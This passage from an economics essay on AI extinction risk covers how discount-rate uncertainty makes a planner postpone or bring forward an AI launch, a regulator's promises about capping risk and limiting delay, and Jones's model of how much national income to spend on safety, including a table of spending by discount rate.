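Uncertainty about an extinction hazard also need not lead people to change their plans, even if they never learn the true hazard. If the hazard is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent a year, people who survive for 30 years should raise the probability of the lower figure to 77 percent, because they were more likely to survive if the hazard was low. The original plan already gave the lower figure that weight from year 30 onwards, so the survivors have no reason to change the plan.

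When the two rates are instead rival views about how much later wellbeing counts, the passing of 30 years is not evidence for either view. If a new committee again gives them equal weight, it values £130 million ten years later at £98 million and takes the £100 million, reversing the original plan. If it used the original plan's weights, 77 and 23 percent, it would value the later sum at £109 million and wait. The reversal is the same inconsistency that Jackson and Yariv found in groups whose members discount at different rates.

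For AI, the reversal is larger when the views are further apart. In the first example, the risk starts at 5 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If ρ is 1 or 5 percent, a planner who intends to wait 10 years launches after 9. If ρ is 0.1 or 5 percent, a planner who intends to wait 34 years but keeps returning to equal weights launches after 29, at a risk of 0.27 percent instead of 0.17 percent. A promise to wait until the risk falls to a set level would fail for the same reason as a promise to wait until a set date, since the later planner would accept a higher risk.

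A government could prevent this by putting the original ethical weights into law or giving an independent body the power to refuse deployment. But a rule that stops successors from changing their minds for bad reasons may also stop them from responding to evidence. Ideally, the rule would let new findings about the AI change the launch date but keep those weights fixed.

### Promises about risk and delay

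Even a planner who wants to keep a promise may be unable to. Gan considers a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and, because a rival might take the lead, to limit how far development falls behind. In his scenario, without new safety knowledge, the risk from the final model would be 57 times the cap, and the most intensive research programme would need about 17 months to bring it down to the cap. Development may take at most 30 months, 12 more than at full speed. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

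He proposes that developers first put all their computing power into safety, then follow the original development path with the larger supply of computing power available by then. If safety research is just productive enough to meet both promises under this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator who made both promises today would be guessing that they could be kept.

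Gan cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who argues that slowing capability gains could give safety researchers another year or two. With the figures from the first example and a ρ of 5 percent, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent or less. With a ρ of 1 percent, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to 4.8 percent or less.

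A small reduction in risk is enough to justify a very short delay. At a ρ of 5 percent, postponing AI's benefits by three days is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 26,000. At 1 percent, a reduction of one in 131,000 is enough. No discount schedule falls noticeably within a few days or weeks, so restarting the schedule would give little reason to break a promise to wait that long. Pressure from competitors is a more likely reason.

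### How much to spend on safety

A planner can also pay for safety without delaying AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of national income in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. At the usual American value of about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5 percent of national income a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

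His model refines this estimate. A person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period, normally ten years. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 - s) = η × δ × V,

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life in years of consumption. At today's values, V is about 180.

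In the main case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, they should spend 8.3 percent.

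Because many of the inputs are guesses, he also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of national income and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

These results give no weight to future generations. People alive today would die in the catastrophe too, and the amounts they already pay to avoid small risks of death are enough to justify the spending. The discount rate matters little. Jones uses 1 percent a year, and raising that to 5 percent with the value of life unchanged lowers the main result only from 15.8 to 11.4 percent. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the main result to 29.5 percent.

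The discount rate matters much more if the planner counts every later generation. The next table shows Jones's main case for such a planner, with a stable population and each future life-year worth six years of today's consumption.

| Utility discount rate | Best spending, share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 3% | 18% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 1% or 5%, equal odds | 26% |

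A planner who discounts at 5 percent a year values all of humanity's future at only 120 years of consumption per person. People value the rest of their own lives at 180 years of consumption, so this planner spends less on safety than Jones's selfish planner. Uncertainty between discount rates of 1 and 5 percent raises spending from 18 to 26 percent.

All these amounts depend on Jones's guess about how much safety money can buy. If spending a year's national income removed only a tenth of the removable risk, instead of half, Jones's selfish planner would spend nothing. A planner who also counted later generations, with a ρ of 1 percent, would still spend 31 percent of national income a year.
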